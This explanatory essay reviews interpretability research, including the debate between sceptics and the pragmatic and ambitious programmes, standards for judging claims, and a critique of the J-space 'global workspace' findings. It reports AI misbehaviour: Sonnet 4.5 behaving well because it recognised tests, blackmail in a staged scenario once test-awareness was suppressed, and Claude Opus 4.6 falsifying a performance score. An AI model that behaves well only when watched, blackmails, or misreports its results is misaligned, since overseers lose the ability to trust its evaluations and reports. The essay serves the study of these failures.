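### A fault that behavioural tests had missed

When Anthropic tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 before release, the rate of misaligned behaviour (conduct at odds with its developers' intentions) unexpectedly fell to 0% on existing tests. According to *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, the model had become much better at recognising tests and chose the most ethical action to pass them.

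Jack Lindsey's team at Anthropic used a single pair of contrasting prompts to derive a direction for the model's awareness of being tested. When they subtracted this direction from the model's activations, the measured rate of misalignment rose to about 8%. From the test scores alone, the company could not have told a well-behaved model from one that behaved well only when it noticed a test.

The rate could also have risen to 8% because changing the activations damaged the model and made it behave badly. Nanda's team calls this a core difficulty of such work. Researchers can check for it by subtracting unrelated directions of the same size. If those raised the rate to 1%, say, most of the increase would come from the loss of awareness, but if they raised it to 7%, the 8% would be only weak evidence that losing awareness had an effect.

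The episode shows the value of looking inside the model, but it is only a modest success at explaining how the model works. Lindsey's team did not need to know how Claude recognises a test, and a sparse autoencoder did no better than the simple direction. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, a talk about his team's new approach, Nanda (2025) uses the case to argue for simple methods tested on concrete problems.

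### Are networks too complex for mechanisms?

In *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (AI Frontiers, 2025), Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott criticise the whole attempt to explain AI models by their mechanisms, not just particular tools. Their first argument is that large models are complex systems, in which huge numbers of weakly connected parts together produce behaviour that none of them has alone. Meteorologists don't follow individual molecules, and psychologists don't track every neuron, so, they argue, AI researchers should likewise start from higher-level patterns.

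The examples show that the smallest parts are often the wrong units, which is a good argument against insisting on single neurons but not against mechanistic explanation. Meteorologists explain a storm by how warm air, moisture and pressure interact, which is a mechanism with larger parts. Hendrycks and Hiscott also point out that models often behave much the same after losing entire layers, and infer that the organisation matters more than the individual components. But an explanation of how the remaining layers compensate would itself be mechanistic.

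Their second argument is that a leading model, whose weights fill terabytes, can't be fully compressed into the kind of explanation people want, one they can hold in their heads. If a paragraph could capture what the model does, nobody would have needed such a large model. A shorter account has to leave out rare cases, which are often the dangerous ones.

This is a strong objection to a short explanation of everything a model does, but researchers can look for a short explanation of one behaviour. The circuit that closes quotation marks has only 12 parts, although it comes from a small model trained to have simple circuits. The point about rare cases is harder to answer. When Friedman and colleagues simplified their bracket models, the simplified versions made errors on unfamiliar nesting patterns, as we would expect if the objection were right. But an explanation can also lead researchers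 to rare cases, as it did for the long lists, so compression does not always hide them.

The third argument is the field's track record. Hendrycks and Hiscott list methods that looked promising and then disappointed, including pixel heat maps, the BERT neurons whose meaning changed with the dataset, and sparse autoencoders. They also describe a 2023 study of Chinchilla, a DeepMind model with 70 billion parameters. After months of work, researchers found a group of components that seemed responsible for a task, but these did worse when the format of the question changed slightly. Hendrycks and Hiscott call the returns on all this research "roughly nonexistent".

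These failures are real, but they involve quite different methods, and pixel heat maps are not inner interpretability as defined here. The Sonnet 4.5 case also came after the essay. The record supports scepticism about the next promising method until it has beaten a baseline.

The same standard should apply to the alternative that Hendrycks and Hiscott favour. Representation engineering, which Hendrycks helped develop, involves finding patterns of activity across many neurons and strengthening or suppressing them. On AxBench, one representation engineering method, linear artificial tomography, scored 0.712 for detection and 0.127 for steering. It was about as good as a badly labelled sparse autoencoder at detection and worse at steering. Difference in means also works with patterns across many neurons, and it beat sparse autoencoders on both tasks, so there is evidence for the higher-level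 approach. But the results depend heavily on the method, and none of these methods steered as well as a prompt.

### Replies to the sceptics

Chris Potts answers several of these objections in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* (2025), although he helped create AxBench. He argues that neural networks are closed, deterministic systems that people built, so they should be easier to understand than living things, which biologists have not given up on explaining. The comparison weakens the argument from complexity, because biologists have explained many mechanisms in very complex systems. But they have no complete explanation of an animal, so the comparison doesn't show that a complete explanation of a large model is possible.

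Potts gives three examples to counter the charge that interpretability has produced no improvements. In 2013, Zeiler and Fergus used a new way of inspecting image classifiers to build one of the best classifiers of its time. The discovery of induction heads led to better designs for state space models, an alternative to transformers. He also says that careful study of how transformers represent word order helped make today's long inputs possible.

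Some of these examples are persuasive, especially the first two, where researchers examined a network and then built a better one. But Potts also counts informal analysis guided by intuition as interpretability, so nearly any improvement to a network would count as an example. The examples also aren't compared with what engineers would have achieved by trial and error. They are better evidence for studying networks closely than for any particular theory or method.

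Potts concedes the most on safety. When OpenAI's GPT-4o became extremely flattering to users, people noticed from its behaviour, and the company fixed it by changing its training and instructions. As far as the public knows, nobody found a circuit or used one to correct the problem. In August 2025, Potts wrote that he still had no success story in safety. The Sonnet 4.5 case, about seven weeks later, partly provides one. He would rely mainly on behavioural testing for now and invest in interpretability for when such tests start to fail, which is roughly what happened with Sonnet 4.5.

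### The pragmatic and ambitious programmes

Nanda's team does not think mechanistic research is hopeless, but it no longer aims to reverse-engineer whole networks. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* starts from the premises that research should help the arrival of AGI (artificial general intelligence, AI with human-level abilities across most tasks) go well and should prove useful within about ten years. The team also reports that it spent much of 2024 improving how accurately sparse autoencoders reconstruct activations, but could not say what a smaller error would allow anyone to do. It learned much more when it tried the tools on tasks.

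The team now chooses a "proxy task" for each project, a measurable problem in today's models that resembles the one it eventually wants to solve. It tries the simplest methods first, such as prompting or a probe. Researchers may develop methods that work only on the proxy. A lie detector that catches only models that openly write "I should lie now" would do well on a test made of such cases but miss real deception.

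Critics object that important discoveries seldom come from people who demand a practical payoff in advance. In the comments on the team's post, one reader points out that Newton and Darwin could not have predicted the uses of their theories before they had them. Another replies that the vast majority of progress comes from small practical steps. Both may be right, in which case the field has to decide how to divide its effort between open-ended research and practical work. The team thinks an additional researcher is more likely to be useful on concrete tasks, but it doesn't ask researchers doing other work to stop.

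Leo Gao of OpenAI, who led the work on weight-sparse transformers, defends the original goal of full understanding in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*. He compares behavioural experiments to debugging a program by printing one value at a time, and full understanding to using a debugger, which can reveal several false assumptions at once. He also argues that future AI will differ greatly from today's models, so a safety method is more likely to keep working if people know why it works.

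Gao believes progress towards this goal can also be measured. The 26 attention heads of the indirect-object circuit have 64 channels each, or 1,664 in all. His team's sparse models perform tasks of roughly similar difficulty with about half a dozen channels and neurons. He acknowledges the comparison is imperfect, because his team trained new models to be simple instead of explaining an existing one. He also says every current method scores zero on the strictest tests researchers can devise. Gao sees this as plenty of room to improve, but a sceptic could take it as a sign that the goal is out of reach.

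A commenter on Gao's post argues that to be certain of the answer to even one question about a model, a person would have to understand the rest of the network well enough to show that nothing in it invalidates the answer. The compact proofs ran into a version of this problem when small unexplained errors added up and ruined the guarantee. Gao could settle for explanations that are much more reliable than today's but not certain. The commenter replies that this would no longer differ much from the pragmatic programme, but still wants the ambitious work to continue because it may carry over better to future systems.

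The two programmes still disagree about how to measure progress. Nanda's team would judge ambitious research by its results on tasks, while Gao wants stricter tests of whether explanations are correct. *The pragmatic interpretability trap*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, warns that judging research by task results will displace testing whether explanations are correct. It argues that interpretability takes a lot of resources and has to compete with less demanding methods that ignore a model's internals, so the projects that survive will be those that improve measured results, whether or not anyone understands the model better.

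The warning is fair for tasks like steering, where a method can succeed without explaining anything. It applies less to tasks that directly reward understanding. Nanda's team recommends one such task, in which Marks and colleagues trained a model to have a hidden goal and asked other teams to find it. A team can succeed only by discovering something true about the model, and the organisers know the right answer.

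## Judging a published claim

A reader of a paper has to decide what its evidence as a whole establishes. Researchers have proposed several sets of criteria for this. Some define a good explanation, some order the steps of an argument, and others list what authors should disclose.

### Valid explanations and good ones

In *Evaluating Explanations*, Kola Ayonrinde and Louis Jaburi set four conditions that a mechanistic explanation has to meet to be valid:

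- **Model-level:** it concerns the network itself, not the rule for picking a word from the network's scores or a search tool attached to it.
- **Ontic:** it refers to things that exist inside the network, so a story that merely helps people remember what the network does would not count.
- **Causal-mechanistic:** it follows a continuous chain of steps from cause to behaviour. A correlation or a general law is not enough.
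- **Falsifiable:** it makes predictions that could turn out to be wrong.

Someone could sort a model's inputs into groups and predict the model's answer from a typical member of each group. This account would be falsifiable, but it wouldn't be a valid mechanistic explanation because it gives no causes. Taken literally, the third condition would also exclude most published circuits, so it seems more sensible to treat it as describing a finished explanation.

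Valid explanations can still be better or worse. Ayonrinde and Jaburi collect "explanatory virtues" from four traditions in the philosophy of science, meaning properties that make an explanation more likely to be true if all else is equal. Here E is the explanation:

| Virtue | What it rewards | Measure |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Fitting the data already collected | P(data given E) |
| Precision | Ruling out much of what might have happened | Average log P(data given E), if E is true |
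| Prior probability | Fitting what people already know | P(E given background theory) |
| Co-explanation | Accounting for observations jointly | log of P(all data given E) / product of P(each observation given E) |
| Unification | Connecting the observations that E predicts | Average co-explanation over possible data |
| Consistency | Containing no contradictions | Yes or no |
| Simplicity | Few entities, or a short description | Number of entities or length |
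| Fruitfulness | Fitting data collected later | P(new data given E) |
| Being hard to vary | Having no small edit that would improve it | log P(data given E) − complexity of E |
| Lawfulness | Appealing to general principles about networks | Yes or no |

For co-explanation, suppose a theory implies that two models either both have a certain circuit or both lack it, with equal probability. The probability of finding the circuit is 0.5 in each model, and the probability of finding it in both is also 0.5. If the two findings were independent, the probability of both would be 0.25. The co-explanation is log₂(0.5/0.25), or 1 bit.

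Requiring a theory to be hard to vary discourages rescuing it with exceptions. The model with the indirect-object circuit often gave the right answer even when every name was repeated, which contradicts the rule "discard repeated names". If an exception for those sentences takes 10 bits to describe and makes the data 16 times more likely, it gains log₂ 16 = 4 bits of accuracy. The explanation's score then falls by 6 bits, so the exception is not worth adding.

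Researchers can seldom calculate these scores, because few mechanistic explanations assign probabilities to data. Ayonrinde and Jaburi instead rate the methods by judgement. They criticise circuit research for studying each task separately and seldom looking for general laws, and they single out compact proofs as promising. Their view of compact proofs is not neutral, because Jaburi also worked on the proofs about group networks. Ayonrinde and Jaburi accept that nobody has settled how to measure simplicity.

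### How far the evidence reaches

Hu and colleagues order the separate inferences behind a mechanism. Researchers first treat the unit as a hypothesis. They then ask whether the network uses the information in that unit, what role each influential part plays, and how the parts are organised. Finally, they look for what stays the same across conditions, and reconsider the unit if necessary. At every step, they ask how much the result depends on how they measured it.

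Whether a claim holds up can depend on whether it concerns single units or groups of them. In one study of the prefrontal cortex, experimenters excluded every neuron that was individually selective for task information and could still read that information from the combined activity of the remaining neurons. Anyone who studied only selective neurons would have missed this. Hu and colleagues cite work in which separately trained sparse autoencoders learned different features, but the features covered reproducible subspaces. So a claim about one feature could fail to replicate even when a claim about the subspace holds.

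Hu and colleagues don't expect one study to complete every step, and they want researchers to return to earlier steps as evidence comes in. This makes their scheme easier to apply to a real paper than a definition of validity would be. A reader can ask which step the evidence has reached and whether the conclusion goes beyond it.

### Stating the assumptions

Lin and Liu borrow a rule from economics. A study that compares the wages of people who took a training course with those of people who didn't has to say why the two groups were otherwise comparable. Without that assumption, the difference in wages does not reveal the effect of the course. Lin and Liu want interpretability papers to do the same:

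1. State in the abstract whether the claim is causal or only about an association.
2. If it is causal, name the strategy that leads from the evidence to the cause.
3. List the assumptions in a numbered section, with the reasons for believing them.
4. For each core assumption, test it, show how the conclusions change if it is violated, or say what finding would count against it.
5. Discuss what would be left of the conclusions if the key assumptions failed.

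They list three assumptions behind the indirect-object circuit: the circuit contains every pathway the model uses for the task, patching does not activate parallel pathways, and the logit difference captures the behaviour. By "Validation is not identification", they mean that a high faithfulness score shows what happened under an intervention, but not why that result picks out one mechanism.

Lin and Liu examined ten papers to show that the rule is needed. None had a section devoted to such assumptions. Six discussed some of them informally, and four stated none. Five treated a score such as faithfulness as causal support without a separate account of the assumptions. Lin and Liu chose the papers deliberately rather than at random, and one person coded them all.

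Two coders then extended the audit to 30 papers and again found no section on assumptions. This was not a severe test, because they saw only each paper's title, abstract, method, venue and year. Abstracts seldom mention such a section, so the count would probably have been zero even if many of the papers had one.

The coders also disagreed often. On how fully a paper disclosed its assumptions, they gave the same answer for 57% of papers, when they would have agreed on about 42% by chance. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was

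(0.57 − 0.42) / (1 − 0.42) = 0.26

Lin and Liu found that 19 or 26 of the 30 papers used a score in place of assumptions, depending on how the disagreements were resolved. They accept that the audit cannot show how common the practice is. The case for their rule doesn't depend on the count, because a causal conclusion needs its assumptions no matter how many papers leave them out.

The rule has a limit, as their own example shows. They complain that Wang and colleagues never addressed the danger of parallel pathways that Makelov and colleagues described. But Wang's team published first, and authors can't be expected to list every assumption that someone will later doubt.

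### Checking by other people

Researchers therefore find some problems only after publication. Lan and colleagues want a public platform where researchers can keep adding to a paper's review, with replications, failed replications, criticisms and results too small for a separate paper. Much of this material already exists but is scattered across chat servers, forum posts and private messages. Practices that prove useful on the platform would become guidelines, much as biologists agreed on what a report of a microarray experiment (which measures many genes at once) must contain.

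Lan and colleagues also propose a system for tracking which claims depend on which experiments and on which other claims. If someone discovered that a kind of patching can activate dormant pathways, the system could flag every conclusion that relied on it. This would be useful, but it is still only a proposal, and it needs many people to do work that academic careers seldom reward. Lan and colleagues say that nobody should trust the system until people have tested and refined it in practice.

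Another check is to run the paper's code. This can reveal a reported number that the code does not produce, a missing experiment, or a result that depends on one random starting point. It also lets an outsider change the prompts or the value used for ablation. Lan and colleagues mention Second Look Research, a project that aims to produce open replications of interpretability and safety research. However, a badly designed experiment can reproduce perfectly. For example, McCann's tests of weights and causes could not fail, so they would pass every time anyone ran them.

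Checklists have the same weakness. One guideline Lan and colleagues suggest is to follow correlations with causal interventions. Stander and colleagues did this in their study of group networks, but their interventions turned out to be weak evidence for the coset account, and discovering that required someone to think of the right comparison. Lan and colleagues warn that passing a checklist can create a false sense of rigour, and Lin and Liu expect that some authors would write their assumptions as boilerplate.

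### Seven questions for one claim

The proposals fit together as a series of questions, ordered so that a poor answer to an early one weakens what follows:

1. What exactly is the claim, and what result would contradict it?
2. Do the units hold up when the measurement changes?
3. Does the network use the information, or only contain it?
4. What does each part do, and how do the parts work together?
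5. Which assumptions connect the experiments to the claim?
6. Could a rival explanation produce the same results?
7. Does the claim hold in other models, on new inputs and when other people test it?

A prominent claim from July 2026 is a good test case. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026) report that Claude Sonnet 4.5 has a small set of internal representations that it can put into words, keep active on request and use in reasoning, and that most of its processing does not use them. They compare this set to the "global workspace" of neuroscience. According to that theory, people become aware of information when the brain broadcasts it to many specialised systems.

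They found the representations with a method called the Jacobian lens, or J-lens. A Jacobian is a table that records how much each number in one vector changes when each number in another vector changes slightly. For each layer, they calculated

J = average of ∂(final vector at position t′) / ∂(this layer's vector at position t)

over 1,000 pieces of text and all positions t′ at or after t. Combining J with the model's output weights gives one direction for each token in the vocabulary. Moving an activation along the "spider" direction makes the model more likely, on average, to say "spider" now or later. The J-space is the set of activations that can be built by adding together a few of these directions, usually no more than 25.

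### What the J-space claim covers

In *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues (2026) reviewed the work at Anthropic's invitation. One contributor, Neel Nanda, separates four claims: the model stores intermediate results in some shared space, the J-lens can find that space, the lens is useful in practice, and the space resembles a global workspace. Evidence for one claim may give little support to the others.

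The claim about shared intermediate results is easy to test, since changing a stored result should change the answer. It is harder to say what would contradict the claim that automatic processing bypasses the J-space. Gurnee and colleagues suggest that one could define a task as automatic if it doesn't need the J-space, but then the claim would be true whatever the experiments found. They acknowledge that they can't predict which tasks will need the J-space.

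The public account is also broader than the experiment. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) describes "deleting the J-space entirely" and lists "recalling simple facts" among the things that don't involve it. In the experiment, the researchers removed the ten most active J-lens directions at each position in a band of layers, but kept the directions for any token the model was about to output. Performance on multiple-choice knowledge questions barely changed, but on trivia questions the model had to answer in its own words, it fell well below that of Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model. The evidence supports a division between the tasks they tested, but not a general one between simple recall and higher thought.

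Gurnee and colleagues compared the J-lens with two older methods on six sets of prompts that each required a known but unspoken intermediate concept. The J-lens recovered the concept more reliably on all six, and changing how they calculated it made little difference. But it can only name concepts that are single tokens, so "prompt injection" appears as two words. Some of its word lists make no sense, and Gurnee and colleagues have not measured how often this happens. They also can't tell whether the first third of the network lacks such content or the lens fails to read it there. The lens's directions are therefore a useful approximation, but the evidence does not show that they are the model's own units.

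### Whether the model uses the J-space

The evidence is strongest here. Completing "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is" requires identifying the animal as a spider. The J-lens showed "spider" in the middle layers, although the word appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. When the researchers replaced the "spider" component with an "ant" component of equal strength, the answer changed from 8 to 6. Similar swaps succeeded on 70% of 50 prompts in Sonnet 4.5.

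They then tested whether the J-space itself carries the effect or only overlaps with whatever does. Without using the lens, they found a direction for each intermediate concept by averaging activations over prompts that implied it. They split each direction into a J-space part, which accounted for roughly 10 to 15% of its variance, and a remainder. Swapping the J-space part changed the answer on 61% of 90 prompts, compared with 28% for the remainder. When they swapped the remainder but held the J-space part at its normal value, the answer changed on only 6%. If the J-space only reflected a result that the model computed elsewhere, swapping the J-space part should have had less effect.

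The experiments on verbal reports are weak evidence by comparison. As Gurnee and colleagues point out, the researchers chose these directions for their effect on what the model says, so changing them should be expected to change what it says it is thinking about. The test of reasoning about spiders is better because choosing the directions this way did not guarantee that it would succeed.

Much less is known about what the parts do. Some part of the network has to write "spider" into the J-space, and another has to read it and supply the number of legs. Gurnee and colleagues have not found the mechanism that determines what enters the J-space. In the external commentary, Nanda describes the J-lens as a way of finding variables rather than algorithms, and doesn't expect it to reveal much about how the model computes those variables.

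Gurnee and colleagues give some evidence about organisation. They found that MLPs in the middle layers amplified J-lens directions up to about ten times as much as random ones. They also identified the 1% of attention heads in those layers that best relay J-space content between positions. Ablating these heads cut the rate at which the model reported an artificially inserted concept from 54% to 9%, and ablating the same number of random heads did not reduce it.

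Anthropic also cites an experiment in which replacing "France" with "China" changed the model's answers about the capital, language, continent and currency together. It concludes that all four computations read one shared representation. But the researchers made the swap at every position across a band of layers, so they would also have changed any separate copies stored along the same direction. Across 16 kinds of question about countries, months, animals and numbers, such swaps worked in 76 of 192 trials (40%). In Hu and colleagues' terms, the J-space work has shown that the model uses the information and has begun to describe the organisation, but it has identified few of the individual roles. By Ayonrinde and Jaburi's definition, it is not yet a complete mechanistic explanation.

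### Assumptions and rivals

The claim assumes at least that the average effect over ordinary text is a fair guide to a particular prompt, that a swap changes the named concept and little else, and that later layers treat the altered activations normally. Gurnee and colleagues discuss several weaknesses of the lens and compare many of their interventions with random directions or random changes of the same size. Nanda warns that each direction contains some error, which interventions can magnify. Doubling the strength of swaps like the one between France and China raised the number of successful trials from 76 to 101, but it also moved the activations further from their normal values.

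These worries matter less for the specific swaps, because damage might stop a model from answering 8 but would not specifically make it answer 6. They matter more for the experiments in which the researchers removed J-space content and performance fell. Most of the tasks that survived required the model to choose, classify or copy a phrase from a passage, while most of those that suffered required it to write its own answer, so the form of the answer could explain part of the difference. Asking the same trivia questions in both forms would help to separate this explanation from the workspace account. Removing J-space content did much less harm to mathematics when the model could write out its steps than when it had to answer at once, which favours the workspace account.

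Nanda considers a rival account of the reasoning experiments. Given "the capital city of the country that makes champagne", the model might arrive at Paris by combining a general direction for French things with one for capital cities, without ever identifying France as a step. Swapping "France" would then work only because it also changes part of "Paris". Gurnee and colleagues found that swapping the intermediate concept took effect earlier in the network than swapping the answer, by a median of about 17%, which counts against this account. But when Nanda repeated the experiment on another model, the two swaps were about equally effective on some prompts, so the rival account may still be right for those.

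The comparison with the brain is the least secure claim. Dehaene and colleagues wanted evidence of "ignition", the abrupt, all-or-nothing entry of information into the human workspace. Gurnee and colleagues responded by giving the model a blend of two country names. About 38% of the way through the network, its activations began to switch sharply to one country or the other. However, the switch appeared in the activations as a whole, and the J-space differed only in sharpening somewhat sooner. Other contributors to the commentary note that the researchers have not shown that the rest of the network consists of separate specialised modules, so "broadcast" may mean something different here. The results support the conclusion that the J-space does some of the same jobs as a workspace, but Gurnee and colleagues do not claim that the model has the brain's architecture.

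### Other models and other people

Gurnee and colleagues repeated key experiments on Claude Haiku 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and Nanda's team replicated the core claims on Qwen 3.6 27B, an open model. That is far more replication than most claims get, and it means the result is unlikely to be a quirk of one model. Nanda had already suspected that such a space existed, and he doubts that all the finer details will hold in other models. The researchers also released their code and prompts, so outsiders can test the method on open models. They can't rerun the main experiments to check the reported numbers, because Anthropic has not released Claude's weights.

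The claim that the lens can expose hidden intentions needs its own evidence. Sonnet 4.5 committed blackmail in none of 180 trials of a staged scenario that tempted it to. After the researchers removed J-lens directions for words such as "fake" and "fictional", it blackmailed in 13 trials, and it wrote that the scenario was a test 3% of the time, down from 71%. This is evidence that recognising the test contributed to its good behaviour, although it still declined to blackmail in most of the altered trials.

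Inferring a model's intentions from these words is less certain. When Claude Opus 4.6 falsified a performance score, "manipulation" appeared in its J-space. The model may have intended to deceive, or it may only have recognised that its text was deceptive, and one word is not enough to tell which. Nanda expects many false positives and would use the lens mainly to suggest hypotheses. A suspicious word is a reason to investigate further, but finding none would not show that a model is behaving well, because, as Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge, well-practised misbehaviour might bypass the J-space altogether.
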